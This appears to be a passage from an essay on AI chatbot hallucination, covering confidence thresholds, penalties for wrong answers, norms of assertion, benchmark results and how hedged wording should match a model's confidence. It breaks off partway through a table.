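The claim about incentives follows from arithmetic and is hard to dispute. It is less certain that these incentives explain why deployed models still hallucinate. To establish that, researchers would have to train similar models towards different scoring rules and compare how often they guess.

### Deriving the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers. The right penalty for a given threshold follows in four steps:

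1. Let c be the system's confidence in its answer, and let a wrong answer cost L points. An answer then has an expected score of c − (1 − c)L.
2. Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only if c is greater than (1 − c)L, which is the same as c/(1 − c) > L.
3. The tester wants answering to break even when confidence equals a threshold t, so she sets L = t/(1 − t).
4. Since c/(1 − c) rises as c rises, answering now pays only if c is greater than t.

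A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, a threshold of 75% requires 3, and a threshold of 90% requires 9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.) The penalty is the number of right answers needed to make up for one wrong answer. The expected scores for the 1,000 questions are:

| Policy | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
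| Answer everything | 864 | 728 | 456 | −360 |
| 50% threshold | 854 | 748 | 536 | −100 |
| 75% threshold | 758 | 716 | 632 | 380 |
| 90% threshold | 588 | 576 | 552 | 480 |

In each column, the policy whose threshold matches the penalty does best. The policy that is best without a penalty comes last when the penalty is 9.

The American SAT used to subtract marks for wrong answers in this way, and India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine have done so too. Candidates usually know the penalty, and Kalai and colleagues would tell models as well, by adding an instruction to each question that states the threshold and the penalty. If testers keep the penalty secret, the lighter it is, the more the scores favour models that rarely abstain. If they state it, a single model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural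 calibration. Testers can check for it by counting right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

Stating the penalty for a mistake works well in a test but is harder in ordinary use. Someone who asks when the Millbrook library closes on Saturdays doesn't say how bad a wrong answer would be for her, so the developer has to choose a threshold for her.

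### What the stakes change

Mistakes vary greatly in the harm they do. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the maximum load of a lift. They consider a uniform 1-point penalty for mistakes better than none, but not appropriate everywhere. In the 2025 paper, they had concluded that penalties based on real harm were impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

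It seems obvious that higher stakes call for a higher threshold, but this is only partly true. Let r be the value of a right answer, s the value of silence and w the value of a wrong answer. By the same reasoning as before, answering pays only if confidence exceeds

t = (s − w)/(r − w)

With r = 1, s = 0 and w = −3, the threshold is 75%. If the stakes are ten times as high, the values become 10, 0 and −30, and the threshold is still 75%. It rises only when errors become worse compared with the benefit of a right answer. For a question about the dose of a dangerous drug, w might fall to −99 with r and s unchanged, which raises the threshold to 99%. The threshold falls when silence is harmful. If someone in a burning building asks which door leads to the stairs, saying nothing may be almost as bad as naming the wrong door. With r = 1, s = −1 and w = −3, the threshold is 50%.

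One threshold may not be enough even for a single question. Suppose a chatbot says a lift can carry at most 600 kilograms. If the real limit is 800, a few people will take the stairs unnecessarily, but if it is 400, passengers may be in danger. A developer who wants to account for this would need a higher threshold for answers that would be dangerous if wrong.

Philosophers who accept these calculations can support the same policy while disagreeing about whether the standard for assertion rises with the stakes. On DeRose's view, the standard for "know" varies with the conversation, so a defender of the knowledge norm can say that asserting something requires more evidence when more depends on it. Others can say that the standard for assertion stays fixed, and that a speaker with enough evidence to state a drug dose should still keep quiet out of prudence.

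A threshold that varies with the stakes also makes plain answers harder to interpret. If a chatbot needs 75% confidence to name the director of a film and 99% to state a dose, the two answers look alike but meet very different standards. Users could learn the difference if the developer set thresholds by subject and published them, but not if the system estimated the stakes privately for each conversation.

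### Which norm supports which number

The calculations show how to act once someone has decided how bad an error is. The norms differ on how much support a plain answer needs to be proper, and the calculations don't settle that question.

Mandelkern and Dorst's weak norm is the most permissive. It allowed Liam to say that John would bring Indian food with 55% confidence, so it could allow all 960 answers above the 50% threshold. It could even allow some of the answers at 25%, if the conversation tolerated enough risk and every other answer were much less likely.

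The truth norm supports no threshold below 100%, because any lower one allows some false answers. The justified-belief and reasonable-belief norms require substantial support, which probably excludes the answers at 60% confidence and may exclude those at 85%. But neither norm specifies a number, and Smith argues that no probability is enough by itself to justify a belief.

Defenders of the knowledge norm also reject any purely numerical threshold because, as the lottery example showed, a claim can be as probable as you like without anyone knowing it. Suppose that 50 of the 600 answers at 98% say that some stranger was not born in the first week of March and, like the leap-day claim, rely only on the calendar. All 50 pass a threshold of 90%, but the knowledge norm forbids them.

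A defender of the knowledge norm can still use a threshold to filter answers. A chatbot with 25% confidence in an answer almost certainly doesn't know it, so low confidence is a good reason to withhold a plain answer. When confidence is high, the defender also needs to test what it is based on, such as by checking whether the answer changes when the developer alters the answer's source.

The best way to set the threshold may be to consider what users take a plain answer to mean. If they take "The library closes at 5 p.m." to mean that the chatbot has checked, a chatbot with a 60% threshold will mislead them, even if that threshold maximises its score on some test.

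### When confidence is wrong

The error counts so far assume that the chatbot is calibrated. Suppose it is overconfident, so that it gets fewer answers right in each group than its confidence implies:

| Confidence | Questions | Actual accuracy | Errors expected | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 600 | 90% | 12 | 60 |
| 85% | 200 | 70% | 30 | 60 |
| 60% | 160 | 45% | 64 | 88 |
| 25% | 40 | 15% | 30 | 34 |
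| Total | 1,000 | 75.8% | 136 | 242 |

With a threshold of 75%, the chatbot still gives 800 plain answers, but 120 of them are wrong instead of the expected 42. The 200 answers at 85% confidence should not have passed, since only 70% of them are right. With the matching penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, they score 140 − 180 = −40, so the chatbot would have scored higher by not answering. With a threshold of 90%, the chatbot makes 60 errors, where the developer expected 12.

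She can detect this by comparing the last two columns. If errors are independent, 600 answers at 98% confidence should usually contain between about 5 and 19 errors, so 60 errors show that the confidence figures are too high. She can then correct the figures before applying the threshold, for instance by treating a reported 98% as 90%.

Underconfidence is harder to notice than overconfidence. Suppose the chatbot has 60% confidence in its answers to 160 questions, and 152 of those answers are right. With a threshold of 75%, it withholds all 160. The developer sees no errors, but users don't get the 152 right answers. To discover this, she has to make the chatbot answer those questions during testing.

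Overconfidence also appeared when Kalai and colleagues tested stated thresholds on four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They told the models how much credit they would get for abstaining. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but with thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of a model's answers were wrong, although it had been told to answer only if it was more than 75% likely to be right.

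One experiment tested a simple remedy on four models. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. Under ordinary scoring, this procedure reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy scores would have rejected it. When each question stated the threshold, the procedure improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers. (With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained.) The experiment used default settings and wasn't a controlled comparison of the models. It shows that scoring can determine whether a useful remedy looks like an improvement, but not that developers would adopt the remedy if the scoring changed.

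### Unlike questions with the same confidence

The reference-class problem affects thresholds too, because a chatbot can be calibrated overall but much less accurate on one subject than on another. Suppose that half of the 200 questions at 85% confidence are about the dates of famous treaties and half are about local bus times. If the chatbot gets 99 of the treaty questions and 71 of the bus questions right, its overall accuracy is still 85%.

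The 30 errors match the number expected, so the developer can find the problem only by counting errors by subject, which shows 1 about treaties and 29 about buses. With a threshold of 75%, the chatbot should state the treaty dates plainly and withhold the bus times. This would reduce its plain answers from 800 to 700 and its errors from 42 to 13.

Raising the threshold for every subject would be a cruder solution. At 90%, the chatbot would withhold the bus times but also the 100 treaty dates, 99 of which it got right. Treating subjects separately has a limit too, because a general-purpose chatbot will always get some questions outside the subjects its developer has tested.

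### How often current models answer wrongly

Some newer tests do penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for an abstention. This is the penalty Kalai and colleagues propose for a confidence threshold of 50%. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. In November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.

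Scores have risen considerably since then. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with earlier ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 20 on the earlier version in spring 2026.

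The percentages below show roughly how each model divided its answers. They are estimates from rounded published figures, so they may not add up to exactly 100.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partly right | Wrong as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, earlier version | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

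GPT-5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon got about the same share of questions right, but GPT-5.5 was wrong roughly eight times as often. Most of the difference arose because Gemini usually abstained or gave a partial answer when it couldn't give a right one, while GPT-5.5 usually gave a wrong answer. With a penalty of 9, Gemini's score would still be positive, at about 18. Claude Fable 5.1 got more questions right than either, but its score would be close to zero with a penalty of 3 and about −130 with a penalty of 9. These recalculated scores may underrate Claude, which might have abstained more often if told about the heavier penalty.

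Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It divides a model's wrong answers by all the questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined. Claude Fable 5.1's rate works out at about 69%, although it gave about three right answers for every wrong one. A model can also get a very low rate by declining almost everything it doesn't know. An earlier version of the page listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Gemini 4 Argon now has the lowest rate, at 4%, but it isn't among the three models with the highest net scores, so it can't have got more than about half the questions right.

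These figures show that current models can abstain on a large scale, and that models with similar knowledge differ widely in how often they abstain. The figures are not the error rates ordinary users will see, because the questions are hard tests of recall and everyday questions are often easier.

### Negligent falsehoods

Setting a threshold also requires deciding which errors count as faults. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. They don't specify an acceptable likelihood, because they think the standard should vary with the context and become stricter as the technology improves. In some contexts, they say, even a statement that is more than 50% likely to be true could be unacceptable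 if its wording suggested much more confidence.

A negligent falsehood can be true, despite its name, because the definition concerns only how likely the statement was to be false. Suppose the highest acceptable risk of error is 25%. If the calibrated chatbot answers all 1,000 questions plainly, its 200 answers at 60% and 25% confidence are negligent, including the 106 that happen to be right. Its 42 false answers at higher confidence are not negligent. The answer about Ruth Amsel's birthday is therefore negligent even though it gives the right date. The library answer isn't negligent, because Evans and colleagues don't blame a system that was misled by an outside source it had good reason to believe.

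This proposal comes closest to Lackey's reasonable-belief norm. It judges a statement by what the available information supported and doesn't require the system to believe anything. Lackey's norm also requires a speaker to assert something partly because the evidence supports it, but Evans and colleagues deliberately ignore why the system made a statement. A system that copied the right closing time from a page headed "Opening hours for 2019" could fail Lackey's norm, but under this proposal it would be negligent only if the risk of error was too high.

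Evans and colleagues considered an alternative rule of honesty, under which a system may assert only what it believes. They worry that this rule would be hard to check, because it's unclear what a system believes. It could also backfire, because a system rewarded in training both for honesty and for making some false statement can get both rewards by coming to believe the statement. The negligence standard avoids this by judging a system against what other AI systems of its time can recognise. The overconfident chatbot's 98% confidence therefore doesn't excuse its 60 errors if a comparable system would have recognised the risk.

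The proposal's weak point is that somebody has to decide what is likely to be false. Evans and colleagues suggest that official bodies could certify systems and judge complaints, but warn that political interests could capture these bodies and use them for censorship or propaganda. The danger is greater for questions on which informed people disagree, such as the effects of a minimum wage, than for questions like a library's opening hours.

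### The companies' own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which the company describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behaviour. The first version, from 2024, listed "Express uncertainty" as a default behaviour, as Zvi Mowshowitz records in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*.

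According to Kalai and colleagues, two of whom work at OpenAI, the company specifies only a ranking: a correct answer is better than no answer, and no answer is better than a wrong one. Most tests treat silence as an error. The ranking rules that out, but it doesn't determine how confident a chatbot should be before it answers. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, silence can be worth anything in between. If silence is worth 0.1, the chatbot should answer whenever its confidence exceeds 10%, and if it is worth 0.9, only when its confidence exceeds 90%.

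The ranking most resembles the truth norm when that norm is used to judge how good an answer is, rather than whether the system was permitted to give it. It puts the lucky answer about Ruth's birthday in the top category and the well-supported library answer in the bottom one. The instruction to express uncertainty brings the Model Spec closer to a justified-belief norm, because it makes the system's evidence matter as well as whether the answer is true.

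Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) ranks being ethical, which includes being honest, above being helpful when the two conflict, so a model could not defend inventing someone's birthday as an attempt to help. But Anthropic also rejects help of a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" kind, which counts against a very high confidence threshold for every subject. The company generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, except where errors are so severe that people need to be able to predict and check what the model will do. By that reasoning, a fixed threshold would suit questions about drug doses better than film trivia.

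The constitution's honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, in which the model speaks for itself. They don't cover what Anthropic calls performative assertions, such as arguing as devil's advocate or speaking as a character, which Mowshowitz discusses in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. A model can therefore include a false closing time in a short story without breaking these rules, though it might break them by giving one in reply to a direct question.

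The constitution's standard for sincere assertions starts with the belief norm, under which Claude should assert only what it believes to be true. Claude's confidence should also be calibrated to the evidence. Without this second requirement, the overconfident chatbot could sincerely state all 600 of its most confident answers, including the 60 false ones, without breaking the rule.

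## Choosing hedged or probabilistic wording

A chatbot that can only answer plainly or say "I don't know" wastes information. With a 75% confidence threshold, it would withhold the 160 answers it is 60% confident in, though 96 of them are right. A hedge is a word, phrase or number that marks less than full confidence in a particular claim. Hedging would let the chatbot give these answers without presenting them as settled.

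People hedge so they can offer an answer without claiming to know it. Van Elswyk argues in *Hedged testimony* that without hedges, someone who didn't know an answer would have to keep quiet or state it plainly and mislead the listener. He cites research that found a hedge every fifteen seconds in some settings.

Suppose a user asks when two towns signed a treaty. The chatbot is 60% confident that the year was 1648, 30% confident that it was 1647, and 10% confident that it was some other year. It replies, "The treaty was probably signed in 1648." Philosophers have explained sentences like this in three ways, which differ on what the chatbot needs support for.

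### What "probably" does

On one account, the chatbot fully asserts a weaker claim. It claims that the date is probably 1648, and it is as committed to this as to the claim that the symbol for gold is Au. Sarah Moss has developed this idea in the most detail. According to Easwaran's (2018) review of her book *Probabilistic Knowledge*, she replaces propositions with "probabilistic content" as what people believe, assert and know.

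Greco, in *Review of Probabilistic Knowledge, by Sarah Moss*, sets out how this works. Moss represents a person's opinions by a set of probability measures, each of which says how likely various things are. She uses a set because people are often undecided about how likely something is. Let P be the claim that the towns signed the treaty in 1648, and let μ(P) be the probability that one measure gives it. The contents of three hedged claims are then:

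- "Probably P": all measures where μ(P) > 0.5
- "It is 60% likely that P": all measures where μ(P) = 0.6
- "It might be that P": all measures that include P as a possibility

People who accept a probabilistic claim rule out the probabilities that don't fit it. For example, if the members of a history society are considering whether a statement is 30%, 60% or 90% likely to be true, accepting that it is "probably" true rules out 30%, and accepting that it is "60% likely" leaves only 60%.

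*On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be* describes an alternative, which is to keep the simple content P and attach a degree of belief to it. A second account of hedging treats speech similarly. The chatbot puts forward the same content as it would in a plain answer, but in a weaker speech act, such as a conjecture. In *Hedged Assertion*, Benton and van Elswyk (2020) think that speakers who hedge represent themselves as being in a position weaker than knowledge. "Jane, I believe, left the party, but I don't know that she did" sounds fine, whereas "Jane, I believe, left the party; indeed, I know that she did" sounds odd. They propose that speakers take on less responsibility when they represent themselves this way. A user who hears "probably 1648" can't fairly ask how the chatbot knows, but can ask why 1648 is probable.

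On the third account, the chatbot reports its own evidence or state of mind, as if it had said, "My information favours 1648." That report is true if its information does favour 1648, even if the towns signed the treaty in 1647.

One way to choose between these accounts is to look at how people object to hedged statements. Benton and van Elswyk imagine two conversations in which someone says, "Jane probably left the party." If the question was who *probably* left, the natural objection is that Jane's leaving was improbable, but if the question was who left, the natural objection is that only Jack did. Similarly, a user who asked for the date of the treaty may reply to a hedged answer, "No, it was 1647." The chatbot would be dodging the correction if it said it had only described its information. But if she had asked which year was most probable, a statement about probability would have been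 a direct, unhedged answer.

This supports the weaker-act account for ordinary questions, but that account has a problem with sentences in which "probably" affects only part of the sentence. Someone who asks, "Which of these treaties were probably signed in 1648?" hasn't conjectured anything. Van Elswyk, in *Hedging in discourse*, therefore denies that the word's meaning is to weaken a speech act. He argues that "probably" keeps its ordinary meaning everywhere, and works as a hedge only when the claim it applies to is what answers the question. Moss's theory could then be right about what the word means without explaining when it hedges. If someone asks whether it is unlikely that James Bond is in London, the reply "Yes, it's unlikely" has probabilistic content but isn't hedged.

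Van Elswyk also gives an example that counts against the report account. A speaker who is asked which plant wilted may reply, "Theresa thinks the monstera wilted." This answer is hedged, but it reveals nothing about the speaker's own state of mind.

Philosophers also disagree about whether hedged statements are assertions. If "The treaty dates from 1648, I guess" were an assertion, the knowledge norm would forbid it, even though the speaker claims only to be guessing. Sanford Goldberg suggested that such a statement might be an assertion by courtesy, which we accept because the speaker is trying to help. Benton and van Elswyk object that a speaker who announces that they are breaking a rule still breaks it. They prefer to classify hedged statements as speech acts other than assertion, but admit that this could require a different act for every degree of support.

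They also doubt that theories based purely on commitment can explain hedging, because in those theories, what a speaker conveys about her knowledge is only a side effect. A defender of Marsili's account could answer that a hedge changes the commitment directly, since it changes which challenges the speaker must meet.

### What still needs support

Van Elswyk later proposed a single rule for plain and hedged statements. Under his positional norm, a speaker may use a declarative sentence only if they are in the epistemic position it signals. A plain sentence signals knowledge, so the speaker must know what it states. "Probably" requires that the claim be probable for the speaker, and "I guess" requires only that the speaker guess it.

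The rule also limits what listeners may conclude. If a librarian gets the answer "probably 1648" from a chatbot and prints "Signed in 1648" on a display, she has claimed more than the answer supports. If a visitor asks how she knows, she can't properly refer them to the chatbot, because its answer didn't present the date as known.

On Moss's account, the same norms apply to the probabilistic claim. Under the knowledge norm, the chatbot must know that 1648 is 60% likely to be correct. Under the justified-belief norm, it needs justification for that figure, and under the reasonable-belief norm, a careful reader with the same information would have to find the figure reasonable. Mandelkern and Dorst's weak norm would often permit a plain answer at 60%, so a chatbot following it would need to hedge less often.

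Greco explains that, for Moss, being fairly confident of rain is the same as believing that it will probably rain, and this belief can be knowledge if it is true and not a lucky guess. Moss treats truth here in a deflationary way, so saying "it's true that rain is probable" means only that rain is probable. A dry day therefore doesn't show that the forecast was false. But a chatbot that attached "60% likely" to its answers by habit wouldn't know the figure even if it were right, just as it didn't know Ruth Amsel's birthday.

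The three accounts require support for different things:

| Account | What the chatbot needs support for | If the treaty dates from 1647 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker content | The claim that 1648 is probable | The claim may still have been correct on the available information |
| Weaker act | The date itself, as strongly as "probably" signals | The chatbot should withdraw the date but may have broken no rule |
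| Report | The claim that its information or internal signals favour 1648 | The report may still be true |

A hedge changes which claim needs support, or how much support it needs, but the claim always needs some. For example, it is improper for a chatbot to say "Ruth Amsel's birthday is probably 14 March" when it assigns that date a 2% probability, even if the date is correct.

Greco's main criticism of Moss is that "probable" depends heavily on context. In a fair lottery, we want to say that each ticket is a probable loser, but also that the winning ticket isn't. Both claims can be true only if they rely on different information. Greco worries that this dependence on context would also let people truthfully claim probabilistic knowledge of someone's guilt from statistics alone. Moss replies that we are often morally required to remember that a person may be an exception to the statistics,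 but Greco doesn't think this settles the difficult cases.

The treaty example raises a milder version of the same problem. "Probably 1648" may be right given two later histories but wrong given the treaty itself, which the user may have in front of her. The chatbot can avoid the confusion by saying what it relied on, as in "Judging from two later histories, 1648 is the likelier date."

### Ninety-six right answers or seventy-two

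Suppose the chatbot marks each of its 160 answers "60% likely". If 96 are true, the results support the wording, but if only 72 are true (45%), they don't, and bad luck is a poor explanation. If each answer had a 60% chance of being right and the errors were independent, the number of right answers would usually be between 84 and 108, and would be 72 or lower only about once in 10,000 batches.

No single answer can show that the 60% figure is too high. If the treaty dates from 1647, the model's answer is wrong, but it could be one of the 64 errors expected at 60% accuracy. If the treaty dates from 1648, the answer is right, but a model with 45% accuracy could also have given it.

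Even a regular user would struggle to notice the error. If she checked ten of these answers and found only four right, the chatbot's figure could still be correct, since a chatbot with a correct figure would do that badly about one time in six. Most users check fewer answers than that, because they asked the chatbot in order to avoid looking things up. Developers and outside testers can discover the error by testing the chatbot on questions with known answers. So can an organisation that keeps a record, such as a history society whose members check every date against an archive.

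The three accounts give different verdicts on the batch with 72 right answers. On the weaker-content account, the figure was unsupported in all 160 answers, including those with the right date. On the weaker-act account, the chatbot signalled a stronger position than it had. But on the report account, "I'm 60% confident" could have been true every time, if it matched the chatbot's internal signals. Users who relied on those true reports would still have been wrong more often than right. A developer should therefore correct a system's raw confidence figure before the system reports it, or tell users how often such answers are right.

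If a model's answers are right 45% of the time, replacing that number with "probably" wouldn't help, because the answers are more likely to be wrong than right. "My best guess is 1648" could still be proper, since a guess only has to be better than the alternatives.

A chatbot's stated confidence can match its overall accuracy even when some groups of answers are much more accurate than others. If answers confirmed by two reference works are right 90% of the time and answers from a single old web page only 30%, the chatbot should give each group its own figure rather than mark them all "60% likely".

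If a model gets 96 of 160 answers right, its true accuracy could plausibly be between about 52% and 67%. "About 60%" is therefore a reasonable description, but "61.5%" would suggest more precision than the test can provide.

### Choosing the words

A chatbot that isn't entitled to answer "1648" plainly has several alternatives:

| Wording | What needs support | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably in 1648" | 1648 is more likely than not | The same word covers 55% and 95% |
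| "About 60% likely to be 1648" | Answers of this kind are right about 60% of the time | The figure is wrong or too precise |
| "According to the 2024 register, in 1648" | The register gives 1648 and is worth relying on | The register is wrong or the chatbot misread it |
| "In 1647 or 1648" | No other year is a serious possibility | The right year isn't on the list |
| "I don't know" | The chatbot lacks an adequate answer | It withholds something useful |

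A verbal hedge such as "probably" suits a casual question, where the user only needs to know that the answer is uncertain. A number is more useful when the user has to weigh the risk of error against the effort of checking. If they are using a date from the model to choose which of two archives to visit first, for example, it matters whether that date has a 55% or a 95% chance of being right. A number is appropriate only when someone has tested the system on similar questions, because an untested number looks more informative than a verbal hedge and may be less reliable.

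Unlike a hedge, a named source gives the user something to check. Some languages have grammatical markers for the source of a claim, and van Elswyk argues in *Testimony and grammatical evidentials* that any definition of testimony that excludes sentences with these markers is mistaken. An answer that names its source can therefore still count as testimony.

Attribution makes the biggest difference to the library answer. "According to its website, the Millbrook library closes at 5 p.m. on Saturdays" is true because the website lists that time. Even the knowledge norm permits the chatbot to state what it read there. The user may still find the door locked, but she knew the source of the closing time and could have phoned.

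Suppose a user asks when a library closes, and a chatbot answers with the closing time on the library's website. Because she asked about the library and not its website, the answer also suggests that the page is worth relying on. Van Elswyk observes that someone can report hearing a claim and then add that they don't believe it, so naming a source doesn't by itself show that the speaker agrees. If the chatbot has a reason to doubt the page, such as a heading that reads "Opening hours for 2019", it should mention that too.

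Giving several candidate answers helps when the evidence narrows a question down without settling it. Suppose a chronicle places the treaty after a flood in 1647 and before a fire in 1648. The chatbot may then have enough evidence to state plainly that the treaty dates from 1647 or 1648, and its user will normally infer that it can't be more exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who says that John spends the summer "somewhere in Canada", which suggests that the speaker doesn't know exactly where. But if the chatbot lists the two years only because it has 90% confidence that one of them is right, it should add "probably". A list of candidates is no use for Paul Amsel's birthday, because it would have to contain nearly every day of the year.

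Abstention is best when the chatbot can't improve on the user's own guess. Otherwise it can admit that it doesn't know and add a hedged answer. Van Elswyk points out that "I don't know, but the monstera might have wilted" is more cooperative than "I don't know" alone. For the treaty, the chatbot could reply that it doesn't know the date but that one later history gives 1648.

### Hedging everything, and other abuses

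A developer who is afraid of errors might make the chatbot add "probably" to all 1,000 answers in the earlier example. This satisfies the positional norm for the 960 answers in which the chatbot has more than 50% confidence and breaks it only for the 40 with 25% confidence. The norm forbids speakers from exaggerating their position but allows them to understate it, since anything known is also probable.

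Users would still be worse off if "probably" came before every answer, because it would be no more informative than a general warning. They would see it before answers with a 98% chance of being right and before answers with a 60% chance, so it couldn't help them decide which to check. If they learned that 864 of the 1,000 answers were right and treated every "probably" as 86%, they would trust the 98% answers too little and the 60% answers too much.

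Van Elswyk thinks understatement can also mislead. Someone who says "I think so" suggests that she doesn't know, which gives her listener a false impression if she does. It also gives him less reason to believe the claim than she could have given. Understatement is hard to prove in people, because they can nearly always claim that they felt unsure. It is easier to prove in a chatbot. If 588 of 600 answers marked "probably" are right, the developer has good evidence that the wording is too weak.

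"Might" creates a different problem, because "might" claims are rarely false. "Paul Amsel's birthday might be 9 July" is true on the chatbot's information, but so is the same sentence with any other date. Naming 9 July also misleads the user, who would assume that the chatbot had a reason to mention it. An improbable possibility can still be worth mentioning, though. "The website might be out of date" is useful to someone planning a long journey to the library, because she may not have thought of it. A "might" claim is worth making when the possibility would affect what the user does and the chatbot has some reason to single it out.

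The most harmful hedges protect the speaker while leaving the reader to infer the real claim. Suppose a user asks about missing money at the Millbrook library, and the chatbot replies, "Some people have wondered whether the treasurer can explain it." Even if some have, the reader will take away the suggestion that the treasurer stole the money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Fricker argues that an utterance isn't an assertion if the hearer can't fully determine its intended content or force. Several philosophers disagree, but the suggestion damages the treasurer's reputation just as much whether or not it counts as an assertion.

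Van Elswyk denies that hedging exists to protect speakers. If it did, listeners would gain nothing from hedges and would have little reason to pay attention to them. He contrasts "probably" with "Don't hold me to this", which is meant to reduce the speaker's responsibility but conveys nothing about her evidence. The remark about the treasurer is like "Don't hold me to this". A developer can test such remarks by writing out the claim a reader would infer, with an honest hedge. If the chatbot has no support for "The treasurer probably took the money", it shouldn't hint at that claim either.

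### When a hedge makes an answer permissible

A fallible system may give a hedged answer where it couldn't give a plain one, provided that it has adequate support for the hedged claim and the wording doesn't make that support look stronger or weaker than it is. For example, if tests show that about 60% of similar answers are right, the system may say that the treaty's date is "about 60% likely to be 1648", even though answering "1648" alone would breach the knowledge norm.

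The answer about gold needs no hedge, and "The symbol for gold is probably Au" would mislead a user about how well established the symbol is. Adding "probably" would not make it permissible to assert either of the Amsels' birthdays, because no date is probable. If a user asked for a guess, the chatbot could pick a date, but it should add that it has no information about the right one.

The first answer also has to include the hedge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a speaker who retreats to "probably" after a challenge has replaced her original claim with a weaker one. If a chatbot states the year plainly and adds "probably" only when the user questions it, the first answer was still improper. Other users may have relied on it without questioning it.

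A hedge can match a chatbot's evidence and still be unwise. Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child, and the chatbot is 60% confident that the dose is 5 millilitres. "About 60% likely to be 5 millilitres" may be accurate, but the parent still has to decide how much to give. The chatbot should leave out the dose and direct the parent to the leaflet or a pharmacist.

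## Checking that the wording matches the model's confidence and is understood

If a chatbot is 60% confident that a treaty was signed in 1648 and says it was "probably" signed that year, the wording suits its confidence, but this could be luck. A chatbot that adds "probably" to half its answers at random will sometimes add it in the right place. Even a well-chosen "probably" doesn't help a user who skips over it and remembers only the year. Researchers can test models to find out whether their wording follows their confidence, but they have to test people to find out whether users understand it.

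### Estimating confidence

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to read the probabilities it assigns to tokens. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, did this for multiple-choice questions by rescaling the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D to add up to one. If a model gives A 0.30, B 0.09, C 0.45 and D 0.06, the total is 0.90, so its confidence in C is 0.45/0.90, or 50%. For open questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence.

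Outsiders often can't see a model's probabilities, but anyone can estimate its confidence by asking the same question repeatedly. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, collected 20 further answers to each question and had another language model judge which of them contradicted the original answer. They measured confidence as the share of further answers that didn't contradict it. If a chatbot says 1648 and 8 of the 20 further answers give a different year, its confidence is 60%.

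The easiest method is to ask the model for a percentage, but this can be almost useless for telling a sound answer from a guess, because the figure may hardly change from one answer to the next. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a study by Harsha and colleagues in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, however good their explanations were.

The other methods can disagree too. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, studied models that write out long working before they answer. They estimated confidence in the steps of this working from token probabilities, from repeated sampling and from hidden states, which are the numbers inside the model as it processes text. On a set of very hard expert questions, the average confidence of the model QwQ-32B was 61% by token probabilities, 70% by sampling and 82%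 by hidden states. Only 11% of its final answers were right. (A model can be sure of most steps and still go wrong at one of them, so these figures needn't match its accuracy.)

Which model did better even depended on how confidence was measured. A small DeepSeek model matched its wording to its confidence better than QwQ-32B when confidence was measured from token probabilities or hidden states, but worse when it was measured by sampling. Anyone who reports a system's confidence should therefore say how they measured it, and preferably check it with a different method.

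### Scoring the wording

A simple way to score wording is to count the hedge words in a response, as *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (2024) does. But a count doesn't distinguish "almost certainly" from "perhaps".

Yona and colleagues instead score how decisive the wording is. They define decisiveness as the probability that a reader would give to a claim if she had only the response to go on. Each claim gets its own score, since a response may state that Barack Obama is an American politician and then add, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." A response is faithful if the decisiveness of each claim matches the model's confidence in it:

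faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

If the chatbot is 60% confident in 1648 and states the year plainly, with a decisiveness of 1, its faithfulness is 0.6. If "probably" has a decisiveness of 0.7, "probably 1648" scores 0.9. Needless hedging also lowers the score. If the chatbot is completely confident that the symbol for gold is Au, "probably Au" scores only 0.7.

The table applies this score to the four sample answers, with invented results for the 20 repeats.

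| Plain answer | Repeats that agree | Faithfulness | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | Yes |
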